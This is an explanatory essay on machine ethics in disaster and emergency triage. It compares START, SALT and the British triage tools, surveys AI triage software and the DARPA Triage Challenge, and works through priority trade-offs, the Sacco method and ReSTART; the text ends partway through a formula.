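# Machine ethics in triage: should a system choose who is saved first or present the options?

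## What triage is and what software does in it

Triage means sorting patients by priority when care is too scarce to treat them all at once. Nurses do it every day as patients arrive at emergency departments. Medics do it after earthquakes, bombings and train crashes, where some of the injured may die before anyone reaches them. Any sorting rule involves a judgment about whose need counts for more, and software now does part of the sorting. People disagree about whether a system should decide who goes first or present the options, with the downsides of each, and leave the choice to a person.

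The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and once applied to farm produce. People now use it for almost any decision about scarce medicine. In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) defined it more narrowly, with three conditions. First, care must be at least modestly scarce, because sorting patients is unnecessary when there is enough for everyone and pointless when there is none. Second, a health care worker (the "triage officer") must assess each patient, usually in a brief examination, which distinguishes triage from a legislature's division of a health budget. Third, the officer must follow an established plan, usually an algorithm or a set of criteria.

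The third condition matters for machine triage because it means that human triage was already partly mechanical. Somebody wrote the plan the officer follows and somebody chose to use it, often long before the incident, so part of the moral choice is made before the first casualty arrives. The officer may not depart from the plan at will, as Iserson and Moskop point out in the second half of their article, and nobody asks the patients for their consent.

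### From the emergency department to the disaster

How much hangs on the sorting depends on how scarce care is. Iserson and Moskop line up the common settings from the best supplied to the worst:

| Setting | Care available | Who usually goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Relatively plentiful | The sickest, then the rest in order of arrival |
| Intensive care | Relatively plentiful | Varies; in theory, those who can benefit most |
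| Crash or fire with many casualties | Good locally, plentiful at the hospital | Whoever's treatment gives the best overall outcome |
| Battlefield | Fair locally, usually plentiful after evacuation | In modern armies, as for a crash; in poorly supplied ones, those able to fight again |
| Local disaster | Sparse at first, then growing | Whoever's treatment gives the best overall outcome |
| Widespread disaster | Sparse for a long time | No order; minimal, sporadic treatment |

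In an emergency department, everyone gets treatment eventually, so low-priority patients face a longer wait, with more pain and added risk. After a disaster, some people will get no treatment, and triage determines who they are. A setting can also shift between these situations. An intensive care unit that has run out of ventilators has more in common with a disaster site than with the same unit in an ordinary week.

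The World Medical Association recommended a set of priority categories for disasters, which responders around the world have adopted in some form. Red, or immediate, is for people whose lives are in danger now but whom prompt treatment can save. Yellow, or delayed, is for those who need urgent care but can wait a while for it. Green, or minor, is for small injuries. Black is for the dead and the expectant, who are living casualties the triage officer judges unlikely to survive with the care available. The expectant get comfort care while medics treat others, and some systems give them a separate category. Responders can assign categories using quick schemes such as START, which aims to take thirty seconds or less for each casualty.

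The expectant category is the most troubling for the people who have to use it. Whether a patient belongs in it depends on time and place. The same burns might get a red tag next to a burns unit and a black one in a field. In the association's wording, as Iserson and Moskop give it, the category also includes complex surgical cases that would force a physician to choose between them and other patients, so a black tag can go to someone a surgeon could save. Crews at an ordinary crash rarely use the category, but disaster plans keep it at least until more help arrives.

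An officer can give a casualty too high a priority, which is called over-triage, or too low a priority, which is called under-triage. Both errors occur even in calm surroundings. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, cites an audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments of the US health system Kaiser Permanente, where staff sorted patients on a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. Staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. Most of these errors were over-triage (28.9% of visits), which causes needless tests for some patients and longer waits for others. Under-triage occurred in 3.3% of visits, or about 176,000. Black patients were under-triaged about 19% more often than white patients.

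A more cautious threshold catches more of the very sick but also raises more false alarms. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) projects that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI assistance might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case depends on how those alarms affect everyone else in the queue, which accuracy figures don't measure.

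### Four things software can do

When a casualty is breathing 34 times a minute, software could simply report her breathing rate, perhaps with her heart rate and whether her eyes are open. It could list the options, which are for the one free medic to treat her first or to treat the man with the bleeding leg first, and estimate how each order would affect them both. It could recommend one of those options. Or it could act, by tagging her red and dispatching the medic without anyone's approval.

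A triage system's report has moral content even before the system recommends anything, because it depends on what somebody chose to measure and where they drew the lines. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a contest for triage robots. Its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) count a breathing rate above 35 breaths a minute as one sign of respiratory distress, and accept a measured rate as correct if it is within three breaths of the true one. So a report of 34 could be accepted as correct for a casualty who is breathing 36 times a minute and who, by the contest's definition, needs help with her airway within ten minutes. A list of options has a similar weakness, since a medic in a hurry is unlikely to think of an option that its designers left off.

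The distinction between recommending and acting can also be unclear. Basu describes software that estimates urgency for nurse phone lines, patient portals and emergency departments. Its first estimate can determine whether someone reaches a clinician quickly or waits unseen in an inbox. Although the software officially only advises, it has in effect made the choice for a low-ranked patient whose message nobody has opened.

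### Why a prediction does not settle a priority

Much of the software that researchers test for triage makes predictions about patients, such as their chance of survival or of needing a hospital bed. These predictions are easy to confuse with priorities, which are places in the order of treatment, because a screen that ranks patients by risk looks like a queue.

Some models used at triage predict something other than who should be treated first. In autumn 2024 the Mount Sinai Health System tested a model that forecasts, at triage, whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that the model was 85.4% accurate in a test on 46,912 visits, compared with 81.6% for triage nurses. Its forecasts are useful for planning beds but are a poor guide to who should go first. A patient with a broken hip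 will almost certainly need a bed but can usually wait an hour for it, while someone with a severe allergic reaction may go home the same evening but cannot wait ten minutes for treatment.

Predicting the right thing does not settle the order of treatment either. Suppose there is one medic and two casualties, and the software's figures are perfect. Casualty A has a 30% chance of survival if the medic treats her first and no chance if she waits. Casualty B has a 90% chance if he goes first and 50% if he waits. Treating A first gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 expected survivors, and treating B first gives 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If the aim is to save as many people as possible, B goes first. The ordinary rule of an emergency department is to treat the person in greatest danger first, which here is A. One might also favour A because she has no chance if she waits, while B still has an even chance. People can accept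 all four percentages and still disagree about who should go first, so a better model would not resolve the disagreement.

Iserson and Moskop describe a controversial decision from 1943. When the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea rather than to those with infected wounds. The physicians wanted men back on duty, so they treated those they expected to recover fastest. With another aim, they could have made the same forecast and given the drug to the wounded.

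Researchers working with Mayo Clinic Arizona developed a triage rule in two separate steps, according to HospiMedica's *Simple Triage Protocol Reduces Emergency Department Length of Stay*. They first built a model from nearly 50,000 visits to predict whether a patient would need a bed. They then combined it with a mathematical model of patient flow to produce a rule for routing people through the department. In a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients, the length of stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2%. The rule depended on the goal of efficient flow as well as on the predictions, so a different goal might have produced a different rule.

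### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that make or support moral decisions by explicit principles, learned judgments or both. Builders can write a principle down, for instance that the casualty with the most to gain goes first. They can also train the system on decisions that people have made, from which it may learn preferences that nobody would have put in writing. The field is narrower than the ethics of AI, which also asks how people should build, sell and use machines, but it includes systems that only advise. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes one such system, which the software company built for another DARPA programme. The system scores several courses of action against attributes of human decision-makers, then recommends one, with reasons, and a person can overrule it. Kitware objects that conventional systems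 typically optimise a single figure, such as survival probability, when real triage has to weigh several priorities. The company has a product to promote, but the case of A and B supports this objection.

### Triage software in 2026

Software in emergency departments mostly advises. TriageGO, for example, is a decision-support tool that appears on the nurse's screen. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) studied the economics of this kind of tool at several US sites. Three of the eight authors, including the lead author, work for the diagnostics company Danaher. In *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, Xi (2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a triage tool in use. With the tool's help, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department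 faster.

The wider evidence for these tools is thinner than their spread suggests. Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies, and in the four they could pool, the AI models scored 0.874 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one patient who will deteriorate and one who will not, a model ranks the first as riskier about 87 times in 100. The models predict well, but Ashour and El-Banna caution that this does not establish better results for patients, and they call for prospective trials at several hospitals before routine use.

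In disaster and military medicine, developers are testing machines that do more than advise. DARPA held the finals of its Triage Challenge in November 2026 in College Station, Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado that had struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were in cellars and collapsed buildings, some were slumped in cars, and others were wandering and calling for help. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three robot dogs.

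In the contest's main event, the machines get a ten-minute head start on the medics. They find casualties, estimate breathing and heart rates from a distance, and assign each person a category such as urgent for bleeding, urgent for airway, or non-urgent. DARPA forbids the team to confirm or reject a category that its system proposes. The machines may not touch anyone, so medics give the treatment, guided by a screen that the team designed. The system sorts casualties on its own, but its categories still work as recommendations because the medics choose which casualty to go to. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes a 15-point bonus for teams whose machines run autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. The machines' first sorting would not quite be triage under Iserson and Moskop's definition, since no health care worker has examined anybody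 when the machine sets the category.

The programme is also meant to keep prediction separate from prioritization. In *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026), the programme's manager gives the robots the task to "locate, assess, prioritize" and a parallel data-only contest the task to "predict need for care". The separation was incomplete, because DARPA also scored the data contest on resource allocation.

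Before any drone took off, the people who wrote the contest rules had decided how the robots would rank casualties. Each team must also name the casualties who get the first four to twelve seats out, and DARPA gives top evacuation priority to anyone who is unresponsive but alive. The contest has no expectant category, so a living casualty whom a disaster plan might tag black goes to the front of the line for a seat. This is the sickest-first rule that the table above places in the emergency department.

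## The priority rules of disaster medicine and the values in them

The best-known rule for sorting casualties at a disaster site is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, introduced in 1983. It needs no equipment and little training, because the triage officer checks only a few signs. CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a guide from the US health department, lists them: whether the casualty can walk, whether she is breathing and how fast, whether enough blood is reaching her hands, and whether she obeys a simple command.

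### Four casualties under START

Suppose a bomb explodes in a railway station and one officer has four people to sort. Karim walks towards her, pressing a cloth to a small hole in his chest. Ruth lies still and is not breathing. Joan has a severe head injury, breathes 34 times a minute and does not react to speech. Tom has a broken thigh. He breathes 26 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the officer's hand when asked.

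The officer first asks everyone who can walk to gather in one place and classes them all as green. Karim goes with them, although the fragment in his chest could kill him within the hour. Most people who can walk can also wait, so this step lets the officer turn quickly to the people on the ground. But a few of those who can walk have hidden injuries and wait too long, and whoever adopts START has decided that the time gained justifies this.

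The officer next finds that Ruth is not breathing and tilts her head back to open the airway. If Ruth then took a breath, she would get a red tag. She does not, so the officer gives her a black tag and moves on. On an ordinary day an ambulance crew might try to resuscitate her, but here that would keep Joan and Tom waiting for many minutes. Stopping after one attempt gives Ruth's small chance of survival less weight than the others' better chances. The officer also has to move on without knowing why Ruth stopped breathing.

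START tags anyone who breathes more than 30 times a minute red, so Joan is red and the officer checks nothing further. Somebody chose that cutoff, and DARPA's robot contest uses 35 instead, which Joan's breathing rate does not exceed. More importantly, the officer never judges whether anyone can save Joan. Among people who are still breathing, START ranks by danger and ignores the chance that treatment will work, so Joan gets the same tag as someone who needs only a clear airway and a bed, even if her injury is hopeless.

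Tom's breathing rate is under the limit, so the officer checks his circulation. In the original version of START, she would have pressed on a fingernail and timed how long the colour took to return. A 1996 revision replaced this with a pulse check at the wrist, and its developers reported better accuracy, especially in the cold, according to the history of the *START Adult Triage Algorithm* in a University of North Texas web archive. Cold slows the return of colour even in people who are not bleeding, so on a winter night the older test could give priority to healthy, chilled people. Both tests are rough, and using either means accepting some wrong tags for the sake of speed.

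The last check is whether Tom can follow a command. He can, so he is tagged yellow. If he could not, he would be tagged red. A deaf man with the same broken leg might also be tagged red because he did not understand the command, though this error would at least give him higher priority.

None of the checks concerns age, occupation, wealth or blame for the bomb. In *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, Moskop and Iserson (2007) list life, health, efficient use of resources and fairness as the values that triage systems serve. They also list values that triage sets aside, including a doctor's loyalty to her own patients and the control that owners normally have over medical resources. If Tom's own surgeon arrived at the station, she would have to leave him in the yellow group, and his insurance would make no difference.

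### The same casualties under other systems

CHEMM's description of the black tag takes into account the level of care available, but START's steps do not. An officer following them gives a black tag only to people who have stopped breathing, whether there are one or forty ambulances outside the station.

The US committee behind SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) put that missing question into the procedure. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008) reports that the committee reviewed nine existing systems, found none validated well enough to serve as a national guideline, and so combined parts of most of them. Under SALT, the officer calls on people to walk, then asks the rest to wave. She first examines those who lie still or are obviously bleeding heavily, then those who wave, and finally the walkers. Karim therefore gets his own examination, though a late one.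 Before choosing a category, the officer also gives quick treatment, such as stopping heavy bleeding or opening an airway.

If a breathing casualty fails any of SALT's four checks (obeying commands, pulse, breathing without distress, bleeding under control), the officer has to answer the question in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* flowchart, "Likely to survive given current resources?" If she thinks the casualty is likely to survive, she tags them red. If not, she classes them as expectant and tags them grey. The SALT committee wanted the expectant category to change with the size of the incident and the supplies at hand, and chose a separate colour so that responders could find these people again when more help arrived.

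The committee argues for the category on the grounds that treating someone with little chance of survival may mean that someone with a treatable but urgent injury dies. But a first responder may be unable to judge Joan's chances. Both SALT and START allow for this, so her priority can depend on who finds her. SALT lets an inexperienced officer withhold the category and tag such casualties red until someone more senior comes. START has an optional blue category, described by Moskop and Iserson, which ranks between red and yellow and relieves crews of the fear of leaving someone to die by mistake.

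Britain has used two triage tools since April 2023. Police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews can all use the first, NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool*. They check for walking, severe bleeding, talking, penetrating wounds and breathing, and don't have to count anything. At a casualty collection point, health staff can sort people again with NHS England's *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)* (2023), which adds breathing and heart rates. The categories P1, P2 and P3 correspond to red, yellow and green.

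| Casualty | START | SALT | Ten Second Triage | MITT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim: walking, chest wound | Green | Yellow, or red if he is struggling to breathe | P3, or P1 if a responder notices the wound | P3 |
| Ruth: not breathing | Black | Dead | Not Breathing | Dead |
| Joan: head injury, 34 breaths | Red | Red or expectant, depending on resources | P1 | P1 |
| Tom: broken thigh, 26 breaths | Yellow | Yellow | P2 | P1 |

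Tom moves up under MITT because its normal range is only 12 to 23 breaths a minute. Karim's result under Ten Second Triage depends on the responder's discretion. *Ten Second Triage (TST)* (2023), the training notes from Britain's National Ambulance Resilience Unit (NARU), acknowledges that people with critical injuries may walk at first. It encourages responders who see such an injury to sit the person down and treat him as unable to walk, but only in extreme cases, because doing this freely would give too many walkers a high priority.

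Ruth's case shows the largest change in British thinking. Ten Second Triage has no category for the dead. Responders put her in the recovery position, give her a silver Not Breathing band, and attempt resuscitation only if enough staff are free. NARU reasons that nobody can tell in ten seconds why a heart has stopped, and that a few causes, such as a heart attack or a crush injury, may respond to basic life support. Bereaved families had raised the same concern at inquests. A clinician later reassesses everyone with a silver band and either moves them up to P1 or pronounces them dead. Neither British chart has an expectant category, but under NARU's notes a clinician can pronounce someone dead when resuscitation would be futile or when the resources it would need are not available.

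Some triage systems give children extra help to start breathing again. JumpSTART, the children's version of START, calls for five rescue breaths for a child who is not breathing, where an adult would get a black tag. StatPearls, a medical reference site, gives the age limit as eight and suggests that rescuers who do not know a child's age look for signs of puberty. SALT allows two breaths for a child, partly to save time. Under MITT, staff consider five breaths for children under twelve after immersion in water or smoke inhalation, if resources allow. Critically injured children often stop breathing, so the breaths may do more good for them than for adults, and the extra help need not mean that a child's life counts for more.

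Both British tools also assign every child under two to P1, because serious injuries are hard to detect at that age. One of NARU's training cases is an alert twelve-week-old in a parent's arms. Under Ten Second Triage, the baby goes ahead of Tom even if the baby is uninjured. This over-triage is deliberate, and it makes anyone behind the baby wait longer.

### How accurately people apply the rules

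*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough review of how accurately people apply START, covers 32 studies, most of them simulations with actors, paper cases or computers. Franc and colleagues estimated that people chose the correct category 73% of the time, over-triaged 14% of casualties and under-triaged 10% (the three figures come from separate calculations, so they do not add up to 100). Accuracy was highest for green, at 87%, and lowest for yellow, at 66%. Results in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Franc and colleagues concluded that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool.

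Studies of real casualties have found different patterns of error. After a train crash in the United States in 2002, researchers compared the START categories of 132 patients with their outcomes. *Mass Casualty Triage* reports that responders had categorised 48% correctly, over-triaged 49% and under-triaged only 2%. The same paper cites a review of mass casualty incidents in which patients did worse almost in proportion to the rate of over-triage. Patients wrongly tagged red compete with other red patients for the same ambulances. By contrast, in a study of 100 trauma patients summarised in *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, START under-triaged 33% and over-triaged 12%.

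The evidence is worse for children. When researchers applied several systems to 3,461 children at a South African emergency department, JumpSTART identified about 3% of those with severe injuries, and the best system, CareFlight, identified 48%. These children had everyday injuries and were seen in calmer conditions than a disaster, and a severe injury does not always need immediate treatment, but 3% is still very low.

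*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest British figures, from eight runs of a simulated attack with 37 casualties. Ten Second Triage and MITT both led to the correct category about 80% of the time, with about 13% over-triage and 5 to 6% under-triage. Ten Second Triage took about 10 seconds per casualty, and MITT took 40 seconds when crews used it alone. With MITT alone, it took 23 minutes for every casualty who needed a life-saving intervention to receive it. In the five runs where a team of the same size used only Ten Second Triage, this took between three and seven minutes. Some of the researchers had helped to develop Ten Second Triage, only one run tested MITT alone, and some participants saw the same scene more than once. But the gap in speed is large, and police officers and firefighters did about as well as ambulance crews.

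All these percentages depend on what the researchers counted as correct. They did not specify the standard in 22 of the 32 START studies, and in the rest it was usually expert opinion. The SALT committee pointed out that medicine has no agreed measure of a correct triage decision. A score of 73% therefore mostly shows how often people chose the expected tag, which may not have been the best one. Even a machine that applied START perfectly would still send Karim to wait with the patients who have sprained ankles.

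### Limits from law and professional ethics

International law limits how these rules can rank casualties. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one casualty before another. An army medic therefore may not treat a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy.

"Urgent medical reasons" is open to dispute, however. If urgency means only how soon someone will die without care, the hopeless cases come first. The World Medical Association rejected that order for disasters. In the 1994 version of its statement, which Iserson and Moskop quote, the expectant have no treatment priority, and it is unethical for a physician to keep maintaining a life "beyond hope" when others need the resources. The two texts are consistent only if "medical reasons" includes whether treatment is likely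 to work, as well as how soon the patient needs it.

Military surgeons had moved between these positions long before either text was written. Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, wrote of the 1812 campaign that the dangerously wounded should come first "without regard to rank or distinction". In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed deferring treatment for both the slightly hurt and those who would probably die anyway. According to a surgical manual from the First World War, even a soldier whom surgeons could save might have to wait, and perhaps die, if they could treat a dozen others in the time his operation would take. All three rules are based on medical facts about the wounded, but they give different people priority.

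A different kind of rule, often called reverse triage, gives priority to those who can fight again soonest. Another First World War handbook gave triage two aims, first to conserve manpower and second to serve the interests of the sick and wounded. German military physicians followed the same principle in Russia in 1941, and the American penicillin decision of 1943 had the same aim. The idea survived the 1949 Convention, and Iserson and Moskop find it in a 1958 NATO handbook whose first category was the slightly injured who could return to service.

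According to Moskop and Iserson, reverse triage does the most good only if doctors can treat some soldiers quickly, triage officers can identify those soldiers, and their return makes a real difference to the campaign. Even then, it benefits the army or the country and harms the badly wounded. It may also weaken a promise that soldiers rely on, since they accept mortal risks partly because they expect the best available care if they are hurt. The need for manpower is hard to describe as an urgent medical reason, so reverse triage appears to conflict with Article 12 even when all three conditions hold.

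Some planners would treat injured health workers first in a pandemic, because each one who recovers can care for other patients. This civilian version also ranks people by their usefulness, but it is harder to dismiss because the benefit is medical. Modern armies face the question less often because they can usually evacuate the wounded quickly. The average time from injury to full treatment fell from at least 12 hours in the Second World War to under two in Vietnam.

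### What people who do triage consider fair

In practice, triage officers may care about things that the official rules leave out. *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage* (Ghanbari, Ardalan and colleagues, 2021) drew its evidence from interviews with 30 Iranians in 2017: 21 clinicians with experience of disaster triage, five medical ethicists and four clerics.

 

Everyone interviewed prioritised patients by urgency of need, and nearly everyone also by whether treatment would work. More than half added the chance of survival. Many also named considerations that START does not include. More than half would favour the young when medical needs were similar. Some favoured pregnant women, disabled people or injured rescuers. One anaesthetist said that a father of five or six would surely go before a single man. A nurse admitted to unintentionally paying more attention to children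 and pregnant women.

The interviewees did not agree on all of this, and some opposed special privileges for useful people. Ghanbari and colleagues did not establish how much weight each consideration should get. They interviewed only 30 people, 27 of them men, so the study cannot show what disaster experts in general believe. But it does show that experienced people can hold views about fairness that conflict with a purely medical rule, and that these views can unintentionally affect their decisions.

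### The order within a category

Even a perfectly applied rule leaves much of the order undecided. Suppose the officer at the station has tagged nine people red and the first ambulance has room for two. Neither START nor SALT gives her a way to choose between the nine. The SALT committee acknowledged that some people in each category need treatment sooner than others, but it left the order of treatment and transport within categories to further work.

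Casualties in the same category can differ greatly. HMP Global Learning Network's *A Disaster Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster*, a trade article about a competing method, quotes a Pennsylvania paramedic: "there are reds, and there are REDS!" It also reports that the survival odds of reds and yellows overlap widely, so some yellows are in more danger than some reds. Researchers have built models that compute a treatment order from survival odds and the number of ambulances. Some of the Iranian interviewees would, as a last resort, treat equal cases in order of arrival or draw lots. NARU recommends getting senior clinicians to the scene early so that they can use what it calls "intuitive clinical triage" to pick out the P1 casualties who most need rapid treatment or transfer.

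## When treating the most urgent first saves fewer people

With nine red casualties and two places in the ambulance, the officer could choose by urgency and send the two people who will die soonest without treatment, or choose by benefit and send the two whose chances of survival would improve most if they were treated now. Urgent patients often benefit a lot from treatment, because a surgeon can usually do a lot for someone who is bleeding to death. But an urgent injury can also be so bad that treatment hardly helps, as Joan's head injury might be.

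*Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) used patient data to compare ways of allocating scarce intensive care beds. Estimated survival was lower when beds went to the patients with the highest risk scores than when they went to those with the most to gain from prompt admission. With five beds for 20 people, an estimated 14.1 would survive 90 days, compared with 13.3 if everyone had a bed, which suggests that a bed may harm some patients.

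Some new triage models still rank by urgency alone. Sigle, Berliner and colleagues (2023), in *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation*, order casualties by how long each would live without treatment. In a simulated road crash with ten injured people, the person their model ranked second had been tagged green by START for being able to walk. The model might catch Karim's chest wound too. But it doesn't estimate whether treatment would work, and Sigle and colleagues themselves say that treating the worst cases first gives poor results when resources are scarce.

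### Two casualties and one team

Suppose one team reaches two new casualties, A and B. A will die sooner without help. Her chance of survival is 0.50 if the team treats her first and 0.20 if she has to wait. B's chance is 0.95 if he goes first and 0.60 if he waits. The team could also split up and treat both at once, but the care would be worse, and their chances would be 0.40 for A and 0.65 for B.

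| Option | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors | Lowest individual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| B first | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Split the team | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.40 |

Going first adds 0.30 to A's chance of survival and 0.35 to B's, so B benefits slightly more, although A is more urgent. The expected number of survivors is the sum of the two chances. The last column shows how the worst-placed person fares. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) uses a similar measure of fairness, based on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which says roughly that a fair distribution makes the worst-off as well off as possible.

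Splitting the team is a dominated option. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) formally defines one option as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Compared with splitting, treating A first gives more expected survivors (1.10 against 1.05) and raises the lowest chance of survival (0.50 against 0.40), so anyone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to split. The options that aren't dominated form the Pareto front, which here consists of treating A first and treating B first.

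Over 100 such incidents, treating A first would save about 50 As and 60 Bs, and treating B first would save about 20 As and 95 Bs. Treating B first would save about five more people in total, but about 30 As would die who would have lived if A had been treated first. The probabilities alone can't determine whether that is acceptable, and the two options aren't equally good just because both are on the Pareto front.

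Real triage plans involve this kind of trade-off. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* estimated how a French protocol would have affected 225 intensive care patients during the COVID-19 pandemic if the wards had stayed full. Doctors would have withheld or withdrawn care from the lowest-priority patients, causing 32 more avoidable deaths. The freed beds would have let them treat 92 other people, 60 of whom would have survived, for a net gain of 28 lives.

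The front also depends on which values someone chooses to list. B would rather the team split up than leave him until last, because splitting raises his chance from 0.60 to 0.65. If each person's chance counts as a separate value, none of the three options dominates another, so splitting the team is back on the front.

### How a single score hides the choice

A programmer who wants one answer can combine the two measures into a score, for instance expected survivors plus *w* times the lowest individual chance. The weight *w* sets how much the worst-placed person's chance counts. The scores are then:

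- A first: 1.10 + 0.50*w*
- B first: 1.15 + 0.20*w*

The two scores are equal when 0.30*w* = 0.05, so B goes first if *w* is below one sixth and A goes first if it is above. When *w* is 0.1, treating B first scores 1.17 and treating A first scores 1.15. When *w* is 0.2, A first scores 1.20 and B first scores 1.19. A medic who saw only the final scores might mistake the narrow lead for a medical finding, although the patients are the same in both cases and only the programmer's weight has changed. A system that simply maximises expected survivors also uses a weight, set to zero.

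Weights can also help reveal a trade-off. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes finding the best policy at each of many fairness weights, so that the people affected can see how much of one aim they must give up for the other. For A and B, this would show both options and the weight at which the best choice switches from one to the other.

Even so, varying the weight can miss options. Suppose the team could spend a minute stabilising A, then treat B, then return to A, which gives A a chance of 0.30 and B 0.82, for a total of 1.12. Neither treating A first nor treating B first dominates this plan, so it belongs on the front. But it doesn't get the highest score at any weight, so someone looking for a compromise would not find it by varying the weight. It comes closest at a weight of one sixth, where it scores 1.17 and the other two plans score 1.18.

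*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of liver transplants in the United States. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible rules for how far a donated liver should travel to reach a sicker patient, and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distance for each. They identified the rules that were worse than another rule on at least one measure and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Any rule that policymakers adopt will still rank patients automatically, for example by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, but they can see the penalty's effects before they accept it.

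### When a small error creates the dilemma

All of this assumes that the four chances are right. A five-point error in one of them could create the apparent trade-off. Suppose that A's chance when treated first is really 0.55. Treating her first then gives 1.15 expected survivors, the same as treating B first, and the lowest chance is 0.55 instead of 0.20. Treating B first is therefore dominated, and there is no trade-off.

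If the error runs the other way and A's chance is really 0.45, treating B first yields 0.10 more expected survivors than treating A first, rather than 0.05 more. The weight at which the answer switches then rises from one sixth to 0.4, and a designer who had chosen a weight of 0.2 would send the team to the wrong person by the designer's own standard.

### The Sacco Triage Method

Several groups have built models that compute the order of treatment from estimates like these. The best known is the Sacco Triage Method, which a US company called ThinkSharp developed after the attacks of September 2001. Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009), in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, set out how it works:

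1. A responder gives each casualty 0 to 4 points each for breathing rate, pulse and best response to a command or to pain, for a total between 0 and 12.
2. A formula fitted to hospital records turns the total into a chance of survival. For gunshot wounds, a score of 8 means 71%, a 7 means 54% and a 3 means 7%.
3. A table gives the expected fall in the score for each half hour without proper treatment.
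4. Someone enters how many people the ambulances can carry in each half hour.
5. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, decides how many casualties with each score should leave in each half hour so that the expected number of survivors is as high as possible.

This ranks people by how much they would benefit from being treated first. In the table for gunshot wounds, someone who scores 7 falls to 5 in the first half hour, which cuts their chance of survival from 54% to 23%. Someone who scores 3 falls to 2, which cuts their chance from 7% to about 4%. The first person loses far more from the delay, but START would usually tag the second person red and the first yellow, and send the second person first.

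Navin and colleagues compared the two methods in 18 simulations, each with 60 casualties. With 30 immediate and 30 delayed casualties and room for 20 people every half hour, their method gave 17.0 expected survivors, compared with between 10.5 and 12.2 for START, depending on the order within each category. With 42 immediate casualties and room for only six people every half hour, their method gave 8.4 expected survivors, compared with between 0.4 and 1.6 for START. Fewer people were expected to survive under START because ambulances spent hours carrying people who had almost no chance of surviving.

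The simulations counted survivors with the same estimates that the linear program maximises, so START could not have saved more people in them. They show how much the order of transport would matter if the estimates were right. Independent evidence is more modest. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on 530,695 trauma patients. The Sacco score predicted death slightly better than START did, scoring 0.883 against 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An unadjusted version of the Sacco score did worse than START, at 0.82. These patients had everyday injuries, and predicting deaths well does not establish that transporting patients in the computed order would prevent any.

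Crews can learn the Sacco method's scoring. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* summarises an exercise in which they scored casualties correctly 91.7% of the time with the Sacco method and 71.0% with START. They still preferred START, which they wrongly believed to be more accurate. The order the Sacco method computes is harder to follow than its scoring. In one published case the best sequence of scores was 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, so some scores became the priority again later. Doctors who reviewed the response to a bridge collapse thought the Sacco method would not have helped, because nobody would have entered data before the casualties left.

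### Keeping the tags and changing the order

Mills (2012) reports these two objections in *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*. In response, he and his advisers, Nilay Argon and Serhan Ziya, kept START's familiar tags and changed only the order in which red and yellow casualties leave. Their rule is to delay whichever group would lose less by waiting. In the example, the team would go to B first, because waiting would lower his chance of survival by 0.35 and A's by 0.30.

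The answer changes with time because the two groups decline differently. A red casualty's chance of survival falls quickly from the start. A yellow casualty's chance holds up for a while and then drops. Mills's method, called ReSTART, therefore often sends reds first, switches to yellows at a set moment, and returns to the remaining reds once all the yellows have gone. A simple version calculates the moment like this:

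switch time = *t* − ½ × (number of yellows × round-trip time ÷ number of ambulances)

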